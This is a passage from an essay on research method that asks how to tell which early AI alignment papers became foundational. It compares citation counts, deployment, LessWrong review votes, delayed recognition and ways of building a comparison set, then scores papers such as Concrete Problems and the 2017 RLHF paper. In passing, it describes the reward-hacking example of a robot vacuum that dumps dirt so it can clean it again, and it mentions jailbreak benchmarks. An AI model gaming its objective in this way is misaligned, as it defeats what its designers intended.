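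The citing papers are also mostly recent. The three conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, while two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Today's citation counts therefore mainly reflect what was useful to recent authors, many of whom entered the field after the early papers had become famous or been forgotten.

### Use in deployed systems

A third test is whether systems that people use rely on a paper's method, which an investigator can trace through developers' papers and documentation. The 2017 paper passes easily. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that his colleagues finished a version for language models in 2019, that a follow-up seemed ready for production, and that a team then applied the results to products.

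*Concrete Problems* would probably fail a test based on company adoption, because it has no central method to adopt. A theorem or a warning about a future failure would usually fail too, even if engineers had learned a lot from it. Demonstrations have an advantage because a method that already works in a running system is closer to deployment. Simpler methods may also do better, because engineers have fewer parts to reproduce.

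Companies don't always reveal how they trained a model, and even when they do, people may disagree about what to call the method. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether this was a kind of reinforcement learning, so one investigator might credit the model to RLHF and another might not.

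Interest in a paper's code is easier to count than deployment. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers on the safety of language models using five measures, including citations and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Papers that introduced a benchmark, a standard test for models, averaged lower than other papers on all five. But among papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, the benchmark papers averaged more stars than the others. Whether a trait seems to help a paper can therefore depend on the topic as well as the measure.

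### Expert judgement and the LessWrong review

Experts can recognize a paper that changed how people think even if few papers cite it. In alignment, the best-documented judgments of this kind are votes on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal discussion. Each year its users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. The first review covered 2018, so these votes can't settle the status of *Concrete Problems* or the 2017 RLHF paper. An investigator would need a new panel of experts to judge papers from those years, and its members would already know which ones became famous.

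The votes measure something other than popularity. A reader commenting on the *2018 Review* calculated a correlation of only 0.36 between a post's vote total and its karma, the score from ordinary upvotes. The *2019 Review* also found little correlation.

But the rankings are noisy. Only 59 of 430 eligible users voted in the *2018 Review*, and the median post received votes from 17 people. Moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places. The result also depended on who voted. A ranking by users of the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers, put "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?" in the top ten. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports 408 voters, whose votes were multiplied according to their standing on the site, by as much as 14 in a few cases. "Towards Monosemanticity", the AI company Anthropic's widely cited paper on finding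 interpretable features inside a language model, came 74th in that review.

Experts may also overlook work that gives them nothing to do next. A commenter on the *2019 Review* described "Thoughts on Human Models" as one of the roughly five most important AI safety posts of the previous five years, and was surprised that it ranked so low. One of its authors thought it ranked so low because it criticized existing plans without offering a workable alternative.

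Mainstream framing gives a post no obvious advantage in these votes, because many LessWrong users already take arguments about superintelligence seriously. It is harder to say whether they undervalue demonstrations, because although the leading AI posts of 2018 were arguments, explanations and surveys, so were most of the eligible AI posts.

### The cut-off

The cut-off between foundational and forgotten papers can change the answer as much as the choice of measure. In the invented example, lowering the cut-off from 200 total citations to 40 would make all 50 papers with a mainstream framing foundational. No forgotten paper would then have that framing, so the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to infinity.

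The base rate depends on the starting set too. The 50 posts chosen from 2023 were 0.8% of the 6,264 written that year, but 24% of the 209 that received a review and a positive vote total. Choosing a fixed number also makes the standard change from year to year. The *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* again selected 50 posts, this time from 4,826. Choosing a fixed share of each year's papers keeps the standard steadier. ETO, for example, defines top-cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year.

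### Delayed recognition and the waiting time

According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), highly cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years of publication. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for much longer and then suddenly attracts attention.

Earlier studies had found few sleeping beauties, but they used small datasets and arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper had to sleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

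B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from year 0 to the best year

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t and ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 50 over ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 50 in year 10 scores 5 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 225.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22 million papers from 1900 to 2011, across the natural and social sciences. The invented paper with a score of 225 would be in the top 1% (33 or more) but not the top 1,000 (318 or more). No gap in the scores separated sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. The awakening year was 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, and 1994 for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics.

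For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject. If the same is true of alignment papers, counting only citations from other alignment papers would miss many awakenings.

Practical use of a paper may come at a different time from scientific recognition. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B for 852,919 papers twice, once from citations in patents and once from citations in papers. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, so late recognition by inventors was almost unrelated to late recognition by scientists.

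An alignment paper that nobody has noticed after ten years will probably remain unnoticed. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports an earlier finding that, for papers in a deep sleep, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. But some alignment ideas needed better models. Christiano had expected debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges, to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he wrote in the comments on his post that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. An investigator who judged papers on debate before large enough models existed could have mistaken an early idea for a failed one.

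Waiting also helps to identify papers that were popular only briefly. Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, studied about 578,000 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They found that a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is roughly proportional to

(k + 1)(t + 1)^(−α)

where k is the number of citations it already has and t is its age in years. The exponent α, which sets how fast a paper fades, was about 1.4 for ordinary papers and below 0.85 for milestones. After ten years, the age term falls to about 3% of its starting value for an ordinary paper, but only to 13% for one with an exponent of 0.85. A milestone also has far more citations to multiply that by.

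The thirty milestones in the study made up 0.03% of the papers published in their years. They received about 6% of all citations to papers from those years, and about 14% of the citations made in 2015. Some of this concentration is true by definition, because Reisz and colleagues chose the most cited papers as their milestones. A prediction test is more informative. Among 814 papers with at least 200 citations by the end of 2005, the exponent measured over the first 200 citations predicted well which papers would still get 50 citations a year a decade later. Its mistakes included some papers that looked like milestones at first and then faded, which Reisz and colleagues call "flash in the pan" papers. Anyone who judged papers after a short wait would count these as foundational.

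Citations to machine learning papers seem to decline especially fast. Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum*, found that computer science papers from 1971 to 1980 received 70.5% of the field's citations in that decade, then 29.2%, 6.4% and 2.8% in the next three. The share falls partly because there is a growing number of new papers to cite. Of the four groups of conferences they compared, the machine learning conferences ICML and NIPS had the steepest decline. Steady citation after eight or ten years is therefore a stronger sign of influence in machine learning than in a field where citations decline more slowly.

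### Influence and benefit

Each of the four criteria measures either a paper's influence or experts' opinion of it, but an influential alignment paper may not have made AI safer. The RLHF paper is the clearest case, because people who agree that it was influential disagree about whether it did good.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended RLHF as a basic solution researchers needed before they could make progress on harder problems. Debate and other more ambitious methods build directly on it, and training models with it makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures researchers want to study. He thought RLHF had mattered little to companies' profits so far, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

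Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

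Christiano answered that RLHF would have come "sooner or later", and that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat interface, easy access and the public's failure to notice how good language models had become. He thought a similar product trained on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

Some of the disagreement was about scale. When Habryka said he meant $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which appeared to have been trained without RLHF and behaved badly enough that he considered it commercially unviable. Another commenter blamed poor training, and Habryka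 accepted that this was plausible, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

Christiano's claim that RLHF was coming anyway weakens the case that his work did harm, but it also limits the credit the work deserves for any good that followed. He found especially persuasive the objection that most follow-up work only began to succeed with models larger than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

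A trait that predicts a paper's influence may not predict progress on alignment. For example, a paper may become influential because its demonstration shows companies that a method is useful, which could speed up the technology that worries alignment researchers. The same demonstration may also give those researchers something real to study. A likelihood ratio based on citations or deployment can't separate these effects.

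### Fixing the criterion in advance

Before anyone scores a trait, the investigator should fix the criterion, the range of years, the cut-off and the waiting time. The investigator should then repeat the analysis with at least one other criterion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a public protocol that fixes similar choices for a different question. The protocol specifies a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, five yes-or-no features, a rule for what counts as evidence, and two people to code each paper.

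A reasonable main criterion is to count an early alignment paper as foundational if it ranks in the top 10% of its publication year, from 2016 to 2018, by citations from alignment papers in its first eight years. Every paper from those years will have had eight years to collect citations by the end of 2026. A second analysis can count all citations and keep everything else the same. If mainstream framing predicts success only in the second analysis, the most likely reason is that papers with that framing have more potential citers. If it predicts success in both, the number of potential citers probably isn't the whole explanation.

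## Building a comparison set from the same years

Picking out the top 10% of alignment papers from 2016 to 2018 requires a list of the other 90%. Those forgotten papers form the comparison set, and they are also the most likely to be missing from any list compiled today.

For a research idea to be remembered, someone must take it up as a project, finish a paper and post it, get it past reviewers, and attract discussion and citations. Every list of alignment research starts after one of these steps and leaves out whatever was lost earlier.

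| Filter | What drops out | Lists that start after it |
|---|---|---|
| From idea to project | Ideas that nobody pursued or funded | Lists of grants |
| From project to preprint | Abandoned projects and results that researchers kept private | Bibliographies that accept preprints |
| From preprint to publication | Papers that reviewers rejected or authors never submitted | Conference proceedings and indexes of peer-reviewed work |
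| From publication to discussion | Papers that nobody wrote about | Annual reviews, forum votes and the reference lists of survey articles |
| From discussion to citation | Papers that nobody cited | Collections built from citations |

Papers can succeed without being published at a conference. *Concrete Problems* remained a preprint, so a list of conference papers would leave out one of the field's best-known successes along with many failures.

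Starting late also hides how a trait helped papers through the earlier steps. Suppose that 100 preprints have a demonstration and 100 do not, and that a conference accepts 60 of those with a demonstration and 20 of those without. One in ten accepted papers later becomes foundational, and no rejected paper does. Among the accepted papers, 6 of the 8 foundational ones and 54 of the 72 forgotten ones have a demonstration. Both shares are 75%, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Among all 200 preprints, 94 of the 192 forgotten papers have one, or 49%, so the ratio is 1.5. An investigator who starts with the conference's list would miss that demonstrations predict success in this example.

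### The 2020 database

The best starting point is a bibliographic database that Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Angelica Deibel released in December 2020. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They built it partly to help donors assess research organizations. Some papers, including *Concrete Problems*, were already well known by then, but ChatGPT came out two years later, so its success could not have influenced what they included.

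The core of the database is about 360 papers, preprints, books and reports that 17 organizations with at least a partial focus on AI safety produced between 2016 and 2020. Riedel and Deibel tried to make this part nearly complete. About 570 other items come from earlier years, blogs and other organizations, and coverage there is much less complete. The database separates technical safety, which includes alignment, from "meta" safety, which includes forecasting and governance. Only technical items belong in the comparison set.

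An item had to meet four conditions:

- The challenge of making TAI safe directly motivated the work, and the work had something substantial to say about it. The text did not have to mention TAI, but Riedel and Deibel left out papers that someone would probably have written anyway.
- It dealt with safety and not only with making AI more capable.
- Its intended readers were researchers, not the general public.
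- It met a low bar for seriousness, which any paper on the preprint site arXiv would clear. Peer review was not necessary.

Blog posts faced a higher bar because they also had to be notable in the community. This requirement favours posts that people discussed, so a study of forgotten work should leave blog posts out or analyse them separately.

The way Riedel and Deibel found papers creates a similar division. They asked each safety organization what it had produced, and almost all replied. For everyone else, they relied largely on the references in review articles. An obscure 2017 paper from OpenAI therefore had a good chance of being included, while an equally obscure paper by an unaffiliated student would usually have been included only if a review article cited it.

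The database lists 92 technical items in traditional formats for 2019 and 82 for 2020. Safety organizations produced 73 of the 2019 items and 50 of the 2020 items. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop, though the pandemic may have contributed. Meta safety had no such drop, and counting blog posts would turn the technical drop into a rise. Riedel and Deibel also pointed out that organizations are slow to learn about their own researchers' papers, and that review articles can't cite later papers. The database is therefore probably least complete for its last year or two, which is one reason to study papers from 2016 to 2018.

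The dates also need correcting. The database dates a preprint by its first appearance, but switches to the publication date once a journal or conference publishes it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017, but the database lists it under 2020. An investigator who wants everything from 2016 to 2018 has to check when the items dated 2019 and 2020 first appeared.

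Other people may find the inclusion rules hard to apply. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of practical classification tasks for language models, uses the database's decisions as one of its tests. Crowdworkers received instructions and 50 labelled examples, then five of them voted on each of 100 more items. Their votes scored 0.61 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. GPT-3 scored 0.66, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.34. The crowdworkers were not experts, so two alignment researchers might agree with the database more often. But Riedel and Deibel themselves called judgements of motivation "inherently subjective".

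A public copy of the labelled items, *TAI safety research*, includes rejected candidates, such as a paper on making reinforcement learning more stable. An investigator can therefore apply a different rule to the same candidates without repeating the whole search.

### Steinhardt's objection and Riedel's reply

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, told Riedel that the database favoured large, known organizations. His example was two 2019 papers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on making image classifiers robust. The database included AugMix, which had co-authors at DeepMind. It omitted a paper on common corruptions and perturbations that had no DeepMind co-authors, even though that paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 ranking by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the bias hurt junior PhD students most.

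Riedel replied that the bias favored safety organizations, not large ones, and that small organizations were more likely to answer his emails. He agreed that he had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that this was unfair to them. He added the papers Steinhardt had named, but expected to remove them at the next review because he thought people would have written them even if nobody worried about TAI. Steinhardt answered that the same test would remove about half of DeepMind's papers, which covered almost identical topics. Riedel said he would drop most of those as well.

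Steinhardt then gave an example in which a paper's success could keep it off the list. Verification research tries to prove that a neural network will behave correctly for a range of inputs. If a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, had tried this and academics had ignored it, he expected their papers would have qualified under Riedel's rule. Instead, two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Raghunathan and colleagues, showed promising approaches, and many academics took up the work. Verification then looked like ordinary machine learning that someone would have done anyway. Riedel said that if he noticed such an inconsistency, he would leave out both kinds of paper.

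Steinhardt suggested including at least the early papers that had started a productive line of work. Riedel liked the idea, but neither he nor Deibel had the expertise to judge which papers those were. Adding them would make the database more useful to donors and researchers but worse as a comparison set, because it would include the verification papers that led to productive work and leave out those that didn't.

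If the comparison set omits obscure papers by outsiders, and outsiders tend to write in ordinary machine learning terms, mainstream framing will look more predictive than it is. Suppose that 80% of foundational papers and 60 of 100 forgotten ones have a mainstream framing. The true likelihood ratio is 1.33. If the set omits half of those 60, the share of forgotten papers with a mainstream framing falls to 43% (30 of 70), and the ratio rises to 1.87.

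### Lists from conferences and indexes

The 2026 classification of conference papers does not depend on who wrote them, but it includes only nine safety papers from 2019, while the database has 92 technical safety papers from that year.

Part of the gap comes from the venues. The database accepts preprints, journal articles, theses and papers from any conference, while the classification covers only papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted for their main programmes. The rest comes from the definition. The classification sorts papers into AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. A robustness paper that Riedel and Deibel included because of its motivation could easily end up under reliability. The language model that did the sorting also read only titles and abstracts, so a motive stated only later in the text could not affect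 the category.

Unaffiliated authors can't account for much of the gap, since 73 of the database's 92 papers came from safety organizations. Counting how many of the 92 appeared at the three conferences would show how much of the gap the venues explain. If 30 did, for example, the venues would explain the drop from 92 to 30, and the definition would explain most of the drop from 30 to nine.

The classification starts in 2019, so it doesn't cover papers from 2016 to 2018. Using the same method on earlier conferences would introduce look-ahead bias, because a 2026 model may be more likely to recognize an old paper if its vocabulary later became standard than if its terms fell out of use.

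Keyword searches have this problem too. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. Three of these areas (reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift) are among the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The searches could easily miss a forgotten paper that studied one of them under another name. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant, but that figure does not measure how many relevant papers they missed.

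Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found 2,666 papers by searching Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of peer-reviewed work. To cover important work outside those indexes, they followed citations from 11 highly influential papers and found another 117. After screening, 383 papers remained. An obscure peer-reviewed paper could be included if its keywords matched the search, but an obscure preprint needed a citation link to an influential paper. If these papers were used as a comparison set, its preprints would be better connected than preprints in general.

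ETO defines AI safety much more broadly, including any research on making AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. It counts 11,829 such articles from 2019 to 2024, including only those with at least one author in the United States. The definition would cover much of the work on self-driving cars, which Riedel and Deibel generally excluded. A comparison set that broad would mix a few hundred alignment papers with thousands of others. If most of those others had running systems, the frequency of demonstrations among "forgotten" papers would mostly describe engineering research.

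### Collections built from citations

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a collection of almost 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 seed papers, found by asking the language model Claude and consulting existing lists, then gathered every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude then read about 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about AI safety.

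A paper that has never been cited can still enter this collection if it cites enough of the seed papers. The main problem is that the seeds are papers that a model could already identify or an earlier list already included. Papers that cite three of them mostly continue lines of research that survived. A forgotten paper from a line that died out probably cites other forgotten papers, so the search would miss it. The collection also favours recent work, since a paper from early 2020 could cite only seeds that already existed.

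The collection's creator acknowledges the bias towards the seeds and the gaps in 2020 and 2021. The collection also has few blog posts or papers from outside arXiv. After a reader mentioned Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpreting neural networks, the creator found that nothing from it was in the collection.

Excluding uncited papers causes a different distortion, because it removes a larger share of papers with few authors. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, studied about 47 million papers from all fields, each cited at least once. They found that before applying this filter, 39.0% of single-author papers were uncited, compared with 24.7% of papers with two authors, 18.2% of those with five and 14.5% of those with ten or more. According to their figures, the filter reduced single-author papers from 21.9% of the total to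 17.7%. Huang and Xie warn that their results describe only papers that have entered the citation network.

The percentages may not apply to alignment research. Some of the uncited single-author items are probably editorials or comments, and citation databases have gaps. Still, leaving out uncited papers could easily change how common a trait such as demonstration appears, since building a running system often takes a team. Suppose that half of the forgotten papers have one author and half have ten, and that 20% of the single-author papers and 80% of the ten-author papers have a demonstration. Then 50% of all forgotten papers have one. Removing uncited papers at the rates that Huang and Xie found would raise that share to 55%. If 75% of foundational papers have a demonstration, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.36.

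An alignment paper with no citations is exactly the kind of paper that a comparison set needs.

### Larks's annual reviews

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, reviewed each year's AI safety research for donors from 2016 to 2020. The reviews go through each organization's papers, compare its output with its budget, and often include an opinion on individual papers. Because Larks wrote them within about a year of the papers coming out, later citations could not have affected which papers were included.

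The reviews also record what one informed reader thought of the papers at the time. Larks was sometimes unimpressed. An investigator could compare these opinions with later citation counts, or use them to check whether a paper that now seems clear also seemed clear then.

Larks's annual reviews have gaps, and Larks apologized in the 2020 review for anything overlooked. It includes a paper on AI debate from the very end of 2019 that the previous review had missed, so an investigator should also check the following year's review for each year's papers. Like the database, the reviews concentrate on known organizations.

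If the two sources were independent, their overlap would give a rough estimate of how many papers are missing from both. Suppose list A has 150 papers, list B has 120, and 90 appear on both. List B includes 90 of A's 150 papers, or 60%, so its 120 papers are probably about 60% of a total of 200. The two lists together contain 180 papers, which leaves about 20 on neither list.

Larks's reviews and the database are not independent, because Larks gave Riedel and Deibel feedback and both sources rely heavily on the same organizations. A paper missing from one is therefore more likely to be missing from the other, so the calculation would underestimate how many papers are missing from both.

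### Abandoned, rejected and unpublished work

Lists of grants include projects at an earlier stage than lists of papers do. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, publishes reports on its grants. *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees who received $875,150 in total, and *August 2019* (2019) lists another 13 who received $415,697. An investigator can check whether each research grant led to a paper.

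Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried something close to this, using public information and without contacting the grantees. He did not publish his individual evaluations, partly because they might make researchers who had produced nothing feel bad. Withholding them was considerate, but it is also one way that failures disappear from the record. Grant lists are also limited because some of the grants were not for research papers, unsuccessful applicants do not appear, and most of the papers from 2016 to 2018 came before these rounds.

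Rejected papers are less of a problem, because machine learning researchers often post preprints whether or not a conference accepts their work, and ICLR leaves many rejected submissions online. If researchers neither posted a rejected paper nor published it elsewhere, it is probably lost. There could be many such papers, because the three large conferences usually accept only 20 to 30% of submissions, although authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere.

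The best-documented gap is MIRI's. In November 2018, it announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would stay private unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, its executive director, worried that insights into alignment might help people build more capable AI. He reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider this risk in advance. He also believed that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research.

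Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get feedback. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. In its charter, OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing.

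MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017. MIRI's summary on LessWrong quoted Soares as saying that these had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to keep their main efforts there. Much of this work is easy to overlook because MIRI neither published it nor continued with it. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI entries dated 2020 in the 2020 database are papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier.

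It makes more sense to limit the study to public papers. Work that nobody outside MIRI can read can't become foundational for the rest of the field, however its authors frame it, so including it would not fairly test whether a mainstream framing matters. Leaving it out could still make some traits look less predictive than they are. Soares wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks and was encouraging researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, so its private results may have lacked a mainstream framing more often than published papers did. Adding them to the forgotten group would then lower that trait's frequency there and raise the likelihood ratio.

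### A recommended set

A study of papers from 2016 to 2018 could build its set in five steps:

1. Take every technical item from the 2020 database that first appeared in those years, including borderline and rejected candidates but not blog posts.
2. Add the papers from Larks's reviews that first appeared in the same years.
3. Search arXiv for papers by people outside the 17 organizations. Take the search terms from papers published before 2016 as well as from later ones, so that the search does not depend on vocabulary that the successful papers made popular.
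4. Remove names and affiliations, then have two people apply the same inclusion rule to every candidate.
5. Decide which of the remaining papers are foundational, using the criterion fixed in advance.

The inclusion rule should depend on the problem a paper addresses, not what motivated it. One possible test is whether the paper studies how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or how it might fail to. The 2017 RLHF paper would qualify, as would an obscure student paper on learning from human feedback that never mentioned TAI. This avoids most of the dispute between Steinhardt and Riedel, though people will still disagree about papers on robustness and verification.

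A famous paper that does not appear in any of these sources should stay out of the main analysis. Adding it by hand would give famous papers a way into the comparison set that forgotten ones don't have. If the investigator thinks the search should have found it, they should change the search and rerun it for every paper.

The investigator should also record where each paper came from and calculate the likelihood ratio separately for safety organizations and for everyone else. A similar ratio in both groups would suggest that uneven coverage is not producing the result. (Matching papers on author or laboratory is a separate step, and the number of papers needed depends on how large an effect the study hopes to detect.)

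A simple calculation can show how much missing papers might matter. Suppose the set has 20 foundational papers, of which 14 (70%) have a trait, and 180 forgotten papers, of which 72 (40%) have it. The likelihood ratio is 1.75. If x more forgotten papers are missing and all of them have the trait, the ratio falls to 1 when

(72 + x) / (180 + x) = 0.70

which gives x = 180. The search would have to have missed as many forgotten papers as it found, every one of them with the trait. Omissions on that scale are unlikely for the safety organizations, most of which supplied their own lists, but harder to rule out for everyone else.

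This set would show whether a trait predicted later influence among alignment papers released from 2016 to 2018. It could not show whether the trait helped researchers finish projects or predicted the influence of blog posts. If most of the papers come from the 17 safety organizations, the result may also be a poor guide for a student working alone.

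## How early alignment papers compare on the three traits

Nobody has yet assembled the full set of alignment papers from 2016 to 2018, but an investigator can already try the three scales on famous papers and less famous ones about the same problems. The thirteen papers below were picked by hand and scored in a single reading with the outcomes known, not by two blinded scorers. They can still show that a trait wasn't necessary, if a foundational paper lacks it, or that it wasn't sufficient, if a forgotten paper has it. They can't be used to estimate how common a trait was in either group, because the frequencies depend on which papers were picked.

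The outcomes are uncertain too. Nobody appears to have published the counts needed to rank papers by eight years of citations from alignment research, so the comparison relies on what later researchers did with each paper, particularly in 2025 and 2026. This is a weaker measure, since one recent citation shows only that somebody still knows the paper.

### Research agendas

Amodei and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems* for researchers who wanted something to try, and described its problems as "ready for experimentation today". One proposed experiment tests whether an agent that has to move a block past many vases, in a new layout each time, learns to avoid them without being told to. As in the worked example, the paper scores 0 for demonstration, 2 for framing and, if scorers ignore the length of its list, 2 for simplicity.

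Later researchers treated the list as an outline of the field. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the original a "landmark paper" and discusses each of the five problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real cases to find what the definitions miss. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the original on how hard it is to list everything safe behaviour requires.

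*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark), published in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and posted as a preprint in 2016, had already discussed some of the same problems. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that is supposed to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping its dirt out and cleaning it up again. Amodei and colleagues called this kind of failure "reward hacking".

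The article is much broader than *Concrete Problems*. Its short-term half covers jobs, law, weapons and privacy as well as four kinds of technical work:

- verification (did I build the system right?)
- validity (did I build the right system?)
- security against manipulation
- human control after the system starts running

The long-term half deals with systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of such systems arriving is enough to justify a modest investment in this work, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

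The article by Russell and colleagues scores 0 for demonstration because it reports no experiments. It scores 2 for simplicity, under the same rule about lists, and 2 for framing, because much of its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. A scorer who read only the second half would give it 1 for framing.

The third agenda is "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at MIRI released in 2016. It surveys eight research areas, including ways to limit an AI system's impact. It also scores 2 for simplicity and 0 for demonstration. It scores 1 for framing because it uses the language of machine learning, but its case depends on systems much more capable than those of 2016.

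*Concrete Problems* and *Research Priorities* have identical scores, so the three traits can't explain why *Concrete Problems* had more influence on technical research. *Concrete Problems* suggests experiments, which is one possible explanation, but an investigator would have to score other papers on that feature before giving it any weight.

It is also not obvious that *Research Priorities* failed. It was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many of its own research directions as approaches to the article's broader priorities. An article meant to win support for a field may succeed even if few technical papers build on it.

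Of the three traits, the MIRI agenda differs from the other two papers only in framing. This is consistent with the view that mainstream framing helped research become foundational, but it is one case, and the agenda also came from a different kind of organization.

### Learning from people

The 2017 RLHF paper by Christiano and colleagues replaces a hand-written reward with a model of what people prefer. Three processes run at the same time. The agent tries to maximize the reward that the model predicts. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The model then adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices, using the formula

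P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips. If the totals are equal, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the second figure to 71%.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent couldn't get past the first level of Q*bert. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function was available. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

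The paper scores 2 for demonstration, because it used tasks that other researchers already used and involved real people. It also scores 2 for framing, with opening examples of robots that clean a table or scramble an egg.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" has a lower simplicity score than its reputation suggests. Researchers had learned rewards from preferences before, and the formula it uses to model preferences dates from 1952. But it also trains a deep reward model alongside the agent, and it uses disagreement among several such models to choose which clips to show. Counting both as new gives a score of 1. An earlier paper had chosen its questions in a similar way, so a scorer who treated the method of choosing clips as standard would give 2.

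*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used the same basic approach five years before Christiano and colleagues, who acknowledged this. The agent shows an expert one attempt at a task, and the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far. The agent uses these answers to estimate what the expert values, then picks the next attempt by how much it is likely to improve on the current best.

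Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 rankings, the method caught up with one that starts from an expert's demonstration. But the "expert" was a program that ranked attempts by a fixed rule, so the paper scores 1 for demonstration. It scores 2 for framing because it was motivated by the problem of controlling swarms of robots. It scores 1 for simplicity because the same group had introduced the basic framework only a year earlier, so it was not yet standard, and the rule for choosing attempts was new.

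On the three traits, the 2012 paper by Akrour and colleagues and the later paper by Christiano and colleagues differ only in their demonstrations. This pair is the best evidence in the set that a strong demonstration helps, but the evidence is weak because Christiano and colleagues also had better tools. They scaled up to deep reinforcement learning, which did not exist in 2012.

Two other papers from 2017 make the demonstration look less decisive. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had a person score an agent's behaviour as it played Atari Bowling. A neural network learned to predict these scores, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted score. Because people take time to react, each score applied to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

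Warnell and colleagues trained an agent with fifteen minutes of feedback. It played better than people and often beat its own trainer. Several earlier deep learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even with days of training. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that Christiano and colleagues' method needed a simulator and about 10 million steps, while their own needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop.

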